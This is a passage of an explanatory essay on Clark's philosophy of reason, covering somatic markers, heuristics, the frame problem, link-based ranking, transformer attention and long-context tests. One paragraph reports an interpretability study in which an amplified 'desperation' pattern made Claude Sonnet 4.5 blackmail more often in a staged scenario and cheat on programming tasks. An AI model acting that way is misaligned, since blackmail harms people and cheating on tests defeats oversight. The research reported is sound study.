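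Maia and McClelland had already suggested in their 2004 paper that this might be because the damage cut the connections from knowledge to both choices and sweat glands. They also had a rival explanation of the bad choices. Deck B pays $100 nine times before its first penalty, so a player has to learn to like it and then unlearn the preference, and people with ventromedial damage are known to be poor at such reversals. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had reordered the cards so that the bad decks did not look good at the start, and the patients then did about as well as healthy people. Bechara and his colleagues said that reversing a preference itself requires an emotional signal to stop. But the ventromedial cortex has direct connections to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so the stop signal need not involve the body.

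The reordered decks are the hardest result for Damasio to explain, because patients who lack somatic markers should have failed with them too. It is also unclear what the sweating indicates. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings. The players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they still preferred. The Iowa group suggested that these responses were positive markers. They may have been, but players can't use a signal to choose between good and bad decks if it is much the same for both, and nobody had identified another bodily signal that distinguished them.

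Later evidence for the skin responses is modest. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and performance, which means that sweating accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. In *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, healthy players kept preferring deck B, apparently because it rarely produced a loss. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two further experiments, one in which players sweated more after losses and one in which they sweated more after gains.

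Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, doubt that the markers help people think up options or evaluate them, since E.V.R. could do both in the clinic. They suggest that markers help a person notice that a decision is needed, or act on it once made. Clark could accept this smaller role. Someone who knows which deck is bad and keeps choosing it is not guided by what he knows, so whatever connects knowledge to action belongs in an explanation of reason-governed behaviour. There is good evidence that the ventromedial cortex is part of that connection, but poor evidence that the signal comes from the body or arrives before conscious knowledge.

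### Choosing the city you have heard of

A person can also save effort by following a fast and frugal heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores most of the available information but can still work well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment where people use it, so a rule that is rational in one environment may not be in another.

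Clark's example is a question that Gerigenzer and Daniel Goldstein put to students in the 1990s: which city has more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio? About 62 per cent of the students at the University of Chicago correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of those at the University of Munich. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but many had never heard of San Antonio. They could therefore use the recognition heuristic, which is to infer that if you recognise only one of two things, it scores higher on whatever you want to know. The Americans could not use it because they recognised both cities.

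The arithmetic of this advantage is simple. Suppose there are 100 cities and a student recognises 50. In a random pair, she recognises exactly one city about 50.5 per cent of the time, both 24.7 per cent of the time, and neither 24.7 per cent of the time. Say that the recognised city is the larger one in 80 per cent of the mixed pairs, that her knowledge gives the right answer in 60 per cent of the pairs she recognises, and that she guesses the rest. Her expected score is

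0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.6 + 0.247 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

A student who recognises all 100 cities and knows no more about each of them scores only 0.60. This happens whenever recognition is a better guide than the person's further knowledge.

San Diego was the right answer when Clark wrote, but San Antonio is now the larger city. The 2000 census counted 1.22 million people in San Diego and 1.14 million in San Antonio. The 2020 census counted 1.39 million and 1.43 million, and the Census Bureau's estimates for 2024 are 1.40 million and 1.53 million. A student in Munich who had still never heard of San Antonio would now get the question wrong, and could not tell from the rule that the order had changed. The rule still has some use, because San Diego's metropolitan area remains the larger, at about 3.3 million people, and a city's fame probably depends more on the size of its metropolitan area than on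 its city limits.

Critics doubt that people rely on recognition as much as Gigerenzer and Goldstein claimed. In 2003 Daniel Oppenheimer asked Stanford students to compare the sizes of small towns near the university and invented cities with foreign-sounding names. If the students had followed the rule, they would have chosen the towns they knew, but they usually chose the invented cities. Gigerenzer's side replied that the heuristic is for people who have to guess, and someone who knows that a town is tiny does not have to. That is reasonable, but people then need a way to tell when to set the rule aside, and the rule doesn't include one.

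### Take-the-best

When someone recognises both cities, another rule takes over. Gigerenzer and Goldstein called it take-the-best. The user first ranks the available clues by how often each one points to the right answer, and then does the following:

1. Look at the best clue that you have not yet checked.
2. If it favours one of the two cities, choose that city and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go back to step 1. If no clues are left, guess.

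Suppose you are judging which of two German cities has more people. Neither is the national capital and both hold big trade fairs, so the first two clues don't help. Only one has a football team in the top division, so you choose that one and stop looking. The other city may have a university, a state government and a better train service, but these don't affect your choice because you don't check them.

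Take-the-best can predict new cases slightly better than multiple regression, the standard method for using all the clues, which gives each clue a weight and adds them up. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two in 1999 on twenty sets of real data, on subjects from house prices to school drop-out rates. On the data used to set the weights and rankings, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases from the same sets, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. With few examples to learn from, regression partly fits its weights to chance patterns that don't recur in new cases.

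Ordinary regression is a fairly weak benchmark, though. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love tested a family of methods with regression at one end and simple heuristics at the other. The best performers were usually somewhere in between, giving extra information less weight without ignoring it. A person may still prefer take-the-best because it takes less work.

When Ben Newell and colleagues had volunteers buy information about companies before choosing between their shares, only about a third consistently searched, stopped and chose as take-the-best prescribes. Other experimenters have found that more people follow the rule when information is expensive or has to be recalled from memory, which is when a rule that needs little information would be most useful.

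### Is a gut feeling a heuristic?

Clark suggests that somatic markers are a fast and frugal heuristic. The rule would be something like "if the thought of an option brings back the bad feeling of an earlier loss, drop the option". It reduces a complicated history to one signal that the person can use at once, and it works as long as the future resembles the past. Clark groups it with the recognition heuristic, take-the-best and search engines' ranking of web pages by the links between them.

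The comparison fits the moment of choice well, but it fits the learning that comes before less well. Take-the-best ignores most of the evidence, whereas a useful marker has to sum up a lot of it. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Julie Stout, who found that ventromedial patients choose according to the most recent card, not the whole run of wins and losses. If healthy people's feelings reflect the whole run, they can choose quickly because their brains have already summed up the evidence. Damasio's rule is also less precise than take-the-best, because his account doesn't specify how strong a feeling must be to eliminate an option or what happens when two feelings conflict.

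Feelings can mislead for the same reason recognition can. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that in certain tasks patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. For example, a player offered twenty bets, each with an even chance of winning $3 or losing $2, should take them all, but someone who still feels the last loss may stop.

Clark concludes from such cases that being rational may involve less than we think. Much sensible behaviour may consist of simple responses that suit their surroundings, with an explicit argument only now and then. Clark had noted in 2001 that critics accuse this kind of research of avoiding reason and studying lesser abilities instead. The students in Munich show why the charge is hard to dismiss. They gave the right answer because famous cities tend to be large, which is a good reason, but they need not have thought of it.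 By Clark's working definition, their choice was sensitive to a reason without being guided by one in any richer sense. Critics can object that following the heuristic does not include the ability to ask whether it still applies, which matters after the 2020 census. Clark can accept this and say that reason includes both the simple rule and the occasional check on it, provided that he explains how the check works.

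### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models do well at the gambling task, although they have no bodily reactions to guide them. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared five models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with human players. All five scored significantly higher than the people, and their choices improved faster. Four came close to standard computer strategies for balancing use of the best deck so far against trying others that might be better.

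This supports one claim by Maia and McClelland, that a player can master the game by keeping track of the payoffs, without any bodily signal. It reveals little about how people play, because a model can have every earlier card in its input as text and may have been trained on some of the many psychology publications about the Iowa Gambling Task.

In April 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic reported patterns of activity in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as fear, calm and desperation. These patterns influence what the model does. When the team strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a staged scenario and cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly.

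*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to build an artificial somatic marker. The experimenters took a small model with about a billion parameters and added an emotion pattern back into its activity when it drew on a memory, as Damasio thought the ventromedial cortex does with feelings. Then they gave the model a simplified gambling task. A signal strength of 0.05 was enough to change how the model described a situation, but changing its choices took 0.20. Below that, its choices followed its existing preferences for certain colours and positions. This gap between describing and choosing resembles the one in patients who could name the bad decks but still took cards from them. A stronger signal closed the gap in the model, but nobody has tried that on a patient.

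Neither experiment shows that a model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the experiments may not show that the model has emotions of its own even in a functional sense. Human writing is full of connections between fear, anger and shame, and a model that learns to predict the writing will learn the connections. Strengthening its pattern for fear would then change its behaviour just as strengthening its pattern for Paris would, because it uses both to predict text. Better evidence would be an inner state that changes with the system's own past successes and failures and can't be explained by the emotions in its training data. A somatic marker has to meet the same standard. The woman's stomach tightens because she lost her own money, and reading about somebody else's bad loan would not have done that.

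## Finding what is relevant in everything one knows

The student in Munich who chooses San Diego because she has heard of it needs only one fact. To see that the rule now misleads her, she would have to think of something else she knows, such as a magazine article about people moving to Texas, and the question contains no hint that the article is relevant. Fodor called finding what is relevant the frame problem, and thought it was the hardest thing for a computational theory of the mind to explain. Clark (2002) reports in *Global Abductive Inference and Authoritative Sources* that it had Fodor "worried half to death".

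The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. From these rules alone, a program that paints a chair blue and then moves it to the garden cannot deduce that the chair is still blue. The programmer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean adding almost 100,000 statements. Logicians have since found workable ways to state the general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Fodor's version, finding what is relevant in a large body of knowledge without searching all of it, has proved much harder.

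### A pink elephant over the mantelpiece

Clark introduces Fodor's version with a man who seems to see a pink elephant hovering over his mantelpiece. The man could believe the elephant is there, but if he knows that he sees pink elephants every New Year, and more of them the more champagne he drinks, he should conclude that it is time to stop drinking. He needs facts about New Year and champagne, which he would not find by searching what he knows about elephants.

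His conclusion is an abductive inference, an inference to the best explanation of something observed. People make such inferences all the time. In another of Clark's examples, someone finds the phone off the hook and infers that the neighbour's cat has been in the flat again. Such an inference is global if anything the person knows could bear on it. Fodor held that forming beliefs is global in two ways.

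Belief formation is isotropic, in Fodor's term, because any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other. A biologist can't rule out in advance that sunspots matter to bacteria. Belief formation is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. "I have had too much champagne" is a simpler explanation than "there is a flying elephant in my living room" because it doesn't require changing one's beliefs about zoology, gravity and the locked front door. Nobody could discover this by examining the two sentences alone.

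This is awkward for the account of reasoning that Fodor himself made famous. On that account, computation transforms inner sentences according to their shape, and a sentence's shape shows how its parts fit together but not how it relates to the person's other beliefs. A machine that considered all its beliefs at every step would take far too long, and one that consulted only a few would need some way to choose the relevant ones.

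Fodor thought that some parts of the mind avoid this problem. A module, in his sense, is a specialised system that works with its own restricted store of information. His main example is early vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends and an equally long line with arrow tails still look unequal after you have measured them, because the visual system has no access to your measurements. The system that produced the pink elephant never has to consider champagne, as the man does, because champagne is outside its store. That store is small enough that the system can safely treat everything in it as possibly relevant, and can even find the simplest overall interpretation of its data.

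Some philosophers doubt that human thought is as global as Fodor claimed. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, objects that Fodor argues from norms of how people should reason and draws on little research into how they do. Even if it is rational to prefer the theory that makes the simplest sense of everything, people's beliefs may not respond to overall simplicity. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation, goes further and argues that the norm behind Fodor's argument cannot be satisfied and should be replaced with one that can.

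These objections weaken the Quinean half of Fodor's claim more than the isotropic half. Hardly anyone checks a new belief against all their others, and people hold contradictory opinions for years without noticing. But people do sometimes think of a remote but relevant fact within a second or two, and a theory of reason has to explain how.

### Smoke in the kitchen

Paul Churchland thought that neural networks already explained how we find what is relevant. In 1989 he argued that the problem arises only if we picture knowledge as a long list of sentences that the mind must search. A network stores its knowledge in its connection weights, and that knowledge shapes every input that passes through them. You see a kitchen full of smoke and understand at a glance that the toast is burning. Churchland estimated that a brain-sized network of 10¹¹ neurons could divide its possible states into billions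 of useful categories. An input would reach the right category after passing through a handful of layers, in tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Clark had taken much the same view in the early 1990s. By 2002 he thought Churchland had made the problem look too easy by assuming that every input is tested against all of these billions of categories. Clark pointed out that a given stimulus never reaches most of the brain, because signals travel along particular paths and various regions filter and transform them. If the right signal reaches the right region, Churchland's account explains very well why the response is fast and appropriate, but it doesn't explain how the signal gets there.

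Fodor had anticipated this in 1983. If the mind's bodies of knowledge are densely cross-referenced, there are routes from each to every other, and the frame problem becomes the problem of which routes to follow. Clark calls this the routing problem. Connectionism had changed the form of Fodor's problem without solving it, but Clark thought the new form was useful because computer scientists had just made progress on a similar problem.

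### Ranking pages by their links

In the late 1990s, search engines ranked web pages mainly by the words on them. More than a million pages contained the word "Harvard", and the university's home page was not the one that used it most. Yahoo's home page did not contain the phrase "search engines". In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (1999), Kleinberg proposed ranking pages by the links between them instead, reasoning that someone who links to a page is to some extent vouching for it.

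Simply counting links does not work well enough. Among the pages that Kleinberg collected for the query "java", the ones with the most incoming links included two good sites about the programming language, but also Amazon's bookshop and advertisements for Caribbean holidays. He noticed that the good pages shared something that the merely popular ones lacked. The same pages tended to link to several of them. He called a page that links to many good sources a hub, and a page that many good hubs link to an authority. Each definition depends on the other, so his algorithm starts with equal scores and improves them in rounds:

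1. Ask an ordinary search engine for its top 200 pages. This is the root set.
2. Add every page that a root page links to, and up to 50 of the pages that link to each root page. The collection now has between 1,000 and 5,000 pages.
3. Delete links between pages on the same site, since most of them only help visitors get around.
4. Give each page an authority score and a hub score, all equal to 1.
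5. Replace each page's authority score with the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it.
6. Replace each page's hub score with the sum of the new authority scores of the pages it links to.
7. Rescale both sets of scores so that the squares of each set add up to 1, and go back to step 5.

Steps 5 and 6 are short in matrix notation. Let L be a table with a row and a column for every page, containing 1 where the row's page links to the column's page and 0 elsewhere. If a is the list of authority scores and h the list of hub scores, then

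a = Lᵀh  and  h = La

where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns exchanged. Putting the second equation into the first shows that each round multiplies a by the same matrix, LᵀL. Repeated multiplication by a matrix of this kind turns almost any starting list towards one fixed direction, its principal eigenvector, and Kleinberg proved that his scores converge in this way. In practice, twenty rounds were enough.

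Suppose that the collection contains three possible authorities, A, B and P. Pages H1 and H2 each link to both A and B, page H3 links only to A, and pages X1, X2 and X3 link only to P. So A and P have three incoming links each, and B has two. Without the rescaling, the authority scores develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 59 | 46 | 27 |

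After the first round, A and P have equal scores. H1 and H2 now have hub scores of 3 + 2 = 5, because they link to both A and B, whereas H3 and each of the X pages have only 3. In the second round, A gets 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, B gets 5 + 5 = 10, and P gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. B has overtaken P, although fewer pages link to it. From then on, P's score triples in every round while the scores of A and B grow about 4.56 times, so after twenty rounds P has less than a two-thousandth of A's score. P corresponds to the Caribbean holiday, because plenty of pages link to it but none of them links to anything else in the collection.

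The method worked well on the web of the time. The top authorities for "search engines" were Yahoo, Excite, Magellan, Lycos and AltaVista. Kleinberg printed the top results for four queries, and only one of those pages had been in its root set, where AltaVista had ranked it 123rd. Clark was interested because, after the first step, the algorithm does not use the content of any page. It is as mechanical as Fodor's theory requires and responds only to form, but that form is the pattern of links, which carries information about a much larger body of knowledge than the program reads.

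### Neurons that open and close channels

To turn this into a theory of the brain, Clark needed something that could direct signals once the brain had identified the right resources. He found it in work by the neuroscientist David Van Essen and his colleagues, who had proposed that some neurons carry no information about the world and only control where other information goes. Anderson, Van Essen and Olshausen (2004), in *Directed Visual Attention and the Dynamic Control of Information Flow*, describe a later version. In simplified form, the activity of a unit at one level of the visual system is

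output = (w₁ × input₁) + (w₂ × input₂) + …

as in the measles network, except that the weights are not fixed. Control neurons set them from moment to moment. Say that one input carries a brightness of 7 from the left of the scene and another a brightness of 2 from the right. If the control neurons set the weights to 1 and 0, the unit receives 7. If they switch them to 0 and 1, it receives 2. The wiring stays the same, but different information gets through.

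Anderson and colleagues used this to explain how people can recognise a face from one foot away or a hundred. Control neurons shift and rescale the relevant part of the image so that it always reaches the next stage in a standard form. In their model, about 300,000 points at the entrance to the visual cortex narrow to about 1,000 at the top, and either something conspicuous in the scene or a memory of what the person is looking for can drive the control neurons. Recordings from monkeys fit the general idea, since some visual neurons respond to different parts of the scene when the animal shifts its attention. But the theory also predicts a separate population of neurons whose activity reflects only where attention is directed, and this was still unconfirmed in 2004. Neuroscientists are still testing several rival accounts of routing, including the adjustment of signal strength that Van Essen's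 group favoured.

Clark's proposal combines the two ideas. An input first activates whatever knowledge resembles it most, as Churchland described. This knowledge corresponds to the root set, and it will often miss what the person needs. The brain then uses the associations leading to and from that knowledge to find nearby hubs and authorities, without yet activating their contents. Next, control neurons open channels to these hubs and authorities, creating a temporary module with a small store of well-chosen knowledge. Within this module, the brain can reason by ordinary local methods, as Fodor allowed that vision does. Van Essen's group had assumed that the controls for vision are largely innate. Controls for knowledge about champagne are unlikely to be, and Clark hoped that associations built up by experience could guide them instead.

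### Could a brain rank its own knowledge?

Clark raised three difficulties for his own proposal. One is that web pages consist of symbols, and he doubted that brains store knowledge in that form. He replied that the algorithm does not use a page's contents, so it should not matter what they are. That is right, but the algorithm does need separate pages, and in the networks that Clark admired, the same weights store many things at once. It is hard to count the links between measles and chickenpox if the same connections store both. He could treat whole regions of the cortex as the pages, but the few thousand regions he considered realistic when he criticised Churchland would be too coarse to separate champagne from mantelpieces.

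He also admitted that he could not say how a brain would calculate anything from its pattern of links, and called for research on this. In a footnote, he imagined a network that takes its input from other networks and learns to predict which of them will become active next. It would build a rough map of the brain's associations and could learn from it when to open and close channels.

This gap is narrower than it looks in one respect, because the steps of Kleinberg's algorithm that determine the ranking do not require a view of the whole collection. They only add up the scores of each page's neighbours, and neurons also add up signals from their neighbours. The rescaling needs a total over all the pages, but it only keeps the numbers from growing and leaves their order unchanged. However, the algorithm passes scores along the links in both directions, and a nerve fibre carries signals in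 only one, so a neural version would need a return connection of roughly equal strength for every connection. Many areas of the cortex send fibres back to the areas that supply them, but Clark offers no evidence that the strengths match.

Another of the three difficulties is that the explanation may be circular. Kleinberg says that links encode "a considerable amount of latent human judgment", and *In Defense of Hyperlinks*, a reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the web, likewise describes search engines that "piggyback on human judgments of relevance". If the method works only because people have already decided what is relevant to what, it can't explain how people decide. Clark answers that nobody designed the web's overall pattern. Its hubs emerged as thousands of people added links for their own local reasons. In the brain, too, local processes could produce a useful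 pattern without an intelligent supervisor.

The answer deals with the supervisor but not with the links. Each link on the web exists because an intelligent person thought one page was worth reading for people interested in another, whereas an association in the brain may exist only because two things happened together. Clark would have to show that millions of such associations contain as much information about relevance as millions of human decisions do, and he doesn't attempt this in his paper.

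A more basic problem is that the algorithm finds authorities, which are central to their topic, while Fodor wanted to explain how people find the fact that solves a problem, which may be peripheral. In a man's knowledge of elephants, zoos, ivory and Africa are presumably near the centre and last year's champagne is at the edge, if it is connected at all. In the example with six linking pages, the algorithm suppresses P because P's supporters have no connection to the rest of the collection. That is right if P is a holiday advertisement, but the algorithm would treat a remote fact that turns out to matter in the same way. Kleinberg extended his method to find several separate clusters in one collection, which would bring P back, but something would then have to decide which cluster matters, and that is the frame problem again. Teaching slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics list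 a related weakness called topic drift, in which a search for the jaguar car drifts towards cars in general because those pages have more links.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with an example. A search engine can, in a fraction of a second, find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it is a mystery how anyone works out that these two things are relevant to the problem at hand.

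Clark thought the method might even help with analogy, which Fodor had called isotropy in its purest form. Starting from Honda's home page, Kleinberg's algorithm found Toyota, Ford and BMW, although car makers rarely link to their rivals and their pages shared very little text. It could do this because many hubs already listed Honda and Toyota together. The algorithm recovers comparisons that many people have already made, but it doesn't help the first person to make one. When physicists first compared Ernest Rutherford's atom to the solar system, there was presumably no such list to draw on.

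Clark still faced the difficulty that abductive inference requires a person to weigh relevant beliefs as well as find them. Fodor seemed to think that weighing them means consulting the whole belief system a second time. Clark has a good reply, which is that people evaluate an explanation against whatever they have brought to mind, and often overlook things they know. If the search finds a well-chosen set of beliefs, judging which explanation is simplest within that set is manageable. Fodor would say that Clark must then explain how the search limits the beliefs to consider. Clark can accept that, since he was offering a procedure for doing so, which he regarded as a fast and frugal heuristic that works on any subject. His proposal therefore depends on the quality of the search, which does not look good enough for remote facts.

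Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, propose instead that the brain contains many specialist processes that work at the same time, and a "global workspace" that broadcasts one item at a time to all of them. Each process determines whether it has anything to contribute, and the winning contribution becomes the next broadcast. When the pink elephant enters the workspace, the process that deals with parties and hangovers can respond, as can the one that deals with animals. This restores Churchland's assumption that every body of knowledge can respond, and makes it more realistic by limiting broadcasts to one item at a time. It still leaves open how a process detects that a strange item is relevant to it, and how the brain chooses between several processes that respond at once.

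### Attention as learned routing

Engineers have since built systems that learn their own routing. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, does it with a mechanism called attention. For each word in its input (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of one), the network calculates three vectors. The query represents what information would be useful at this point, the key represents what kind of information this word offers, and the value is the information itself. The network compares the current word's query q with the key k of every earlier word, and of the current word itself, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

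weight of word i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) ÷ the sum of exp(q·kⱼ/√d) over all the words j

Here q·k is large when the two vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in each. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after division by √d, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output comes mostly from the first word's value.

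This is close to the equation that Anderson and colleagues gave for vision, in which weights that change from moment to moment determine what reaches the next level. But it differs in ways that matter for Clark. A transformer has no separate control neurons, because the same activity supplies both the content and the signals that route it. It also doesn't use a pattern of links. It learns what to match with what by backpropagation, from the errors in its predictions, which provides an account of how a system could learn its routes, something Clark lacked. Brains may learn routing differently. O'Reilly and Hazy describe an emerging consensus that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control which activity gets through in the frontal cortex, and these structures are known to learn from reward.

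Attention also avoids part of Fodor's dilemma by brute force. He assumed that no feasible process could consult everything. A standard transformer compares each new token with every token before it, which for an input of a million tokens means about half a trillion comparisons each time the mechanism runs. Computers can now do this, but it takes a lot of computation. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the amount with a quick first pass that scores all the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them for full attention, which is rather like beginning with a root set.

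A language model draws on its input, but most of its knowledge is in its weights. In the simplest models, every weight takes part in processing every word, so Churchland's assumption is literally true of them. This also takes a lot of computation, so many large models instead contain a learned router that sends each word to a few "experts", parts of the network with their own weights. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for any one word. Clark's routing problem has become an everyday engineering problem, and training solves it well enough for these models to compete with ones that use all their weights.

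Tests on long inputs measure how well such models find what matters, and do so more precisely than any test available for people. In the easiest, the experimenter hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that repeats some of its words. Most leading models have passed such tests for years. Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) removed the shared words in a test called NoLiMa. The text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To identify the sentence as relevant, the model has to use background knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, got 99.3 per cent right in short texts and 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens. At the longer length, most of the other models fell below half of their scores on short texts.

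One possible reason is the arithmetic of attention. A relevant word with a matching score of 2 gets most of the weight when the only other words are two irrelevant ones that score 0. With a thousand such irrelevant words, it gets less than 1 per cent, and would need a score of about 8 to regain its share. This can't be the full explanation. In October 2025 Yufeng Du and colleagues reported that models did worse on mathematics, coding and other questions in long inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance still fell when the researchers blocked attention to everything irrelevant. Lipton, a philosopher whom Clark cites, divided abduction into one filter that generates candidate explanations and another that selects among them. These models can likewise succeed at finding the right material but fail at using it.

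Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber of Chroma found in July 2025 that all 18 models they tested became less reliable as inputs grew. The models answered questions about a chat history much better when given only the relevant part, about 300 tokens, than when given the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells software for finding relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the result agrees with the other studies.

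Progress on plain retrieval has been fast. In one test, a very long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a specified one. With inputs of up to a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 76 per cent, and newer models have since replaced both. The prompt specifies exactly what to look for, so the test measures search and is only weak evidence of whether a model can recognise that something unexpected is relevant.

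Oolong, a test that Amanda Bertsch and colleagues published in November 2025, is a rough counterpart to the Quinean side of Fodor's problem. Its questions depend on the entire input, so no small set of relevant passages is enough to answer them. They ask, for example, which kind of message is most common in a long list, or how many times the players rolled a certain number in the transcript of a game. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 per cent. People would also do badly answering from memory after one reading, and most would go back through the transcript with a pencil. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab improved GPT-5's results in a similar way, by keeping the text outside the model and letting it write small programs to search and count.

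## Paper, symbols and tools as working parts of thought

Clark argued in *Reasons, robots and the extended mind* (2001) that much of human reason depends on the kind of help a pencil gives someone going through a transcript. He was partly answering critics who accused embodied cognitive science of studying crickets and walking robots and avoiding reason.

One possible reply is that a series of small changes to basic adaptive responses leads fairly directly to human reason. Clark calls this view cognitive incrementalism, and he thought the complaint was fair against it. If a cricket gained one useful reflex after another, it is hard to say which of them would enable it to do algebra.

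Clark's own answer is that the human brain is good at completing patterns but poor at long chains of logic, and gains advanced reason by joining with external symbols and tools, such as numerals, diagrams and computers. People can therefore reason far beyond other animals despite being biologically close to them. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so brains have had little time to evolve to suit it, which fits this account. But a chimpanzee brought up among pencils and books doesn't learn algebra, so something about the human brain must matter too. Clark accepts this, and supposes that a fairly small biological difference allowed people to start using symbols and that each generation then inherited better ones.

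### Forty-seven times thirty-six

In 1986 David Rumelhart and other connectionists used long multiplication to explain how a pattern-completing brain could reason in steps. Most adults who see "7 × 6" think of 42 at once, much as the measles network goes from symptoms to a diagnosis. Very few can do this with "47 × 36". With a pencil, they can turn the problem into a series of small ones:

| What the person looks at | What comes to mind | What the person writes |
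|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 42 | 2, and a small 4 above the next column |
| 4 and 6, and the small 4 | 24, then 28 | 28, which completes the row 282 |
| the empty second row | a zero goes here first | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 21 | 1, and a small 2 above the next column |
| 4 and 3, and the small 2 | 12, then 14 | 14, which completes the row 1410 |
| the columns of 282 and 1410 | 2, 9, 6 and 1 | 1692 |

When a person does long multiplication on paper, the hardest thing they have to recall is a multiplication table from primary school. The paper stores the intermediate results, and the columns show which digits to combine next. Each thing the person writes becomes part of the pattern they complete in the next step.

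There are symbols here and rules for moving them, as in the classical account, but the symbols are on the page. Turing had modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins argued in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that classical AI then mistook a description of the person and paper together for a description of what goes on in the person's head.

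Even with paper, the person has to know to start on the right, carry, and put a zero in the second row. Rumelhart and his colleagues thought that a network could learn this in the same way, since the state of the page at any moment is a pattern and the next move completes it. That is plausible, but children need years of practice to learn such routines, and nothing on the page shows them when they have forgotten the zero.

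### A duck that nobody could turn into a rabbit

Paper can also help people notice things. Reisberg and Chambers (1986), in *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions*, describe an experiment with the duck-rabbit, a line drawing that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. They first showed 15 people other reversible drawings, to make sure they understood how a figure could reverse. They then showed the duck-rabbit for five seconds, which was long enough to memorise it but too short for newcomers to find both animals. The participants then pictured the figure and looked for the other animal, with hints about where to focus. None of them found it. When the participants drew the figure from memory, all 15 found the second animal in their own drawings.

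Four more tests, with the duck-rabbit and two other figures, gave similar results. Across all five tests, people reversed none of 55 mental images and 51 of 55 drawings. Reisberg and Chambers concluded that a mental image is already understood as an image of something, so there is nothing left to interpret. A drawing exists apart from anyone's understanding of it, so the person who made it can look at it again and interpret it differently.

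They supported this with an outline of Texas lying on its side. When they told 15 people to rotate the image in their minds until it was upright, none recognised Texas. When they told 15 others to think of the left edge as the top, 7 did. Both groups ended up with the same shape in the same position and differed only in how they understood it.

But Reisberg and Chambers's claim was too strong. In 1992 Mary Peterson and colleagues gave people practice figures that reversed in the same way as the duck-rabbit, and about 40 per cent then reversed the duck-rabbit in their minds. *Is ambiguity detection in haptic imagery possible?* reports that 20.6 per cent of 68 people found a new interpretation of a memorised figure by turning it in their heads. So people can reinterpret a mental image, but most find it hard, whereas nearly everyone can reinterpret a drawing.

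That result is enough for Clark's purpose, which was to explain why artists sketch. An artist who only imagined a composition would tend to see in it what they already intended, but they can look at a sketch and reinterpret it. Ilse Verstijnen and colleagues qualified this in 1998. They found that people could combine familiar parts into a new object in imagination alone, but that sketching helped when they had to break up a figure and see a different structure in it, at least if they had been trained to draw. Sketching therefore has a more specific use than storing what won't fit in memory, which is what written digits do in long multiplication.

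### Extra moves in Tetris

The people in both examples have time to spare. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, looked for the same thing in Tetris, a game that leaves players very little time. Shapes of seven kinds fall one at a time down a screen, which in their version was 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player moves each shape sideways and turns it in steps of 90 degrees, trying to fill complete rows. The shapes fall one square every 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) at first and speed up to one square every 100 milliseconds.

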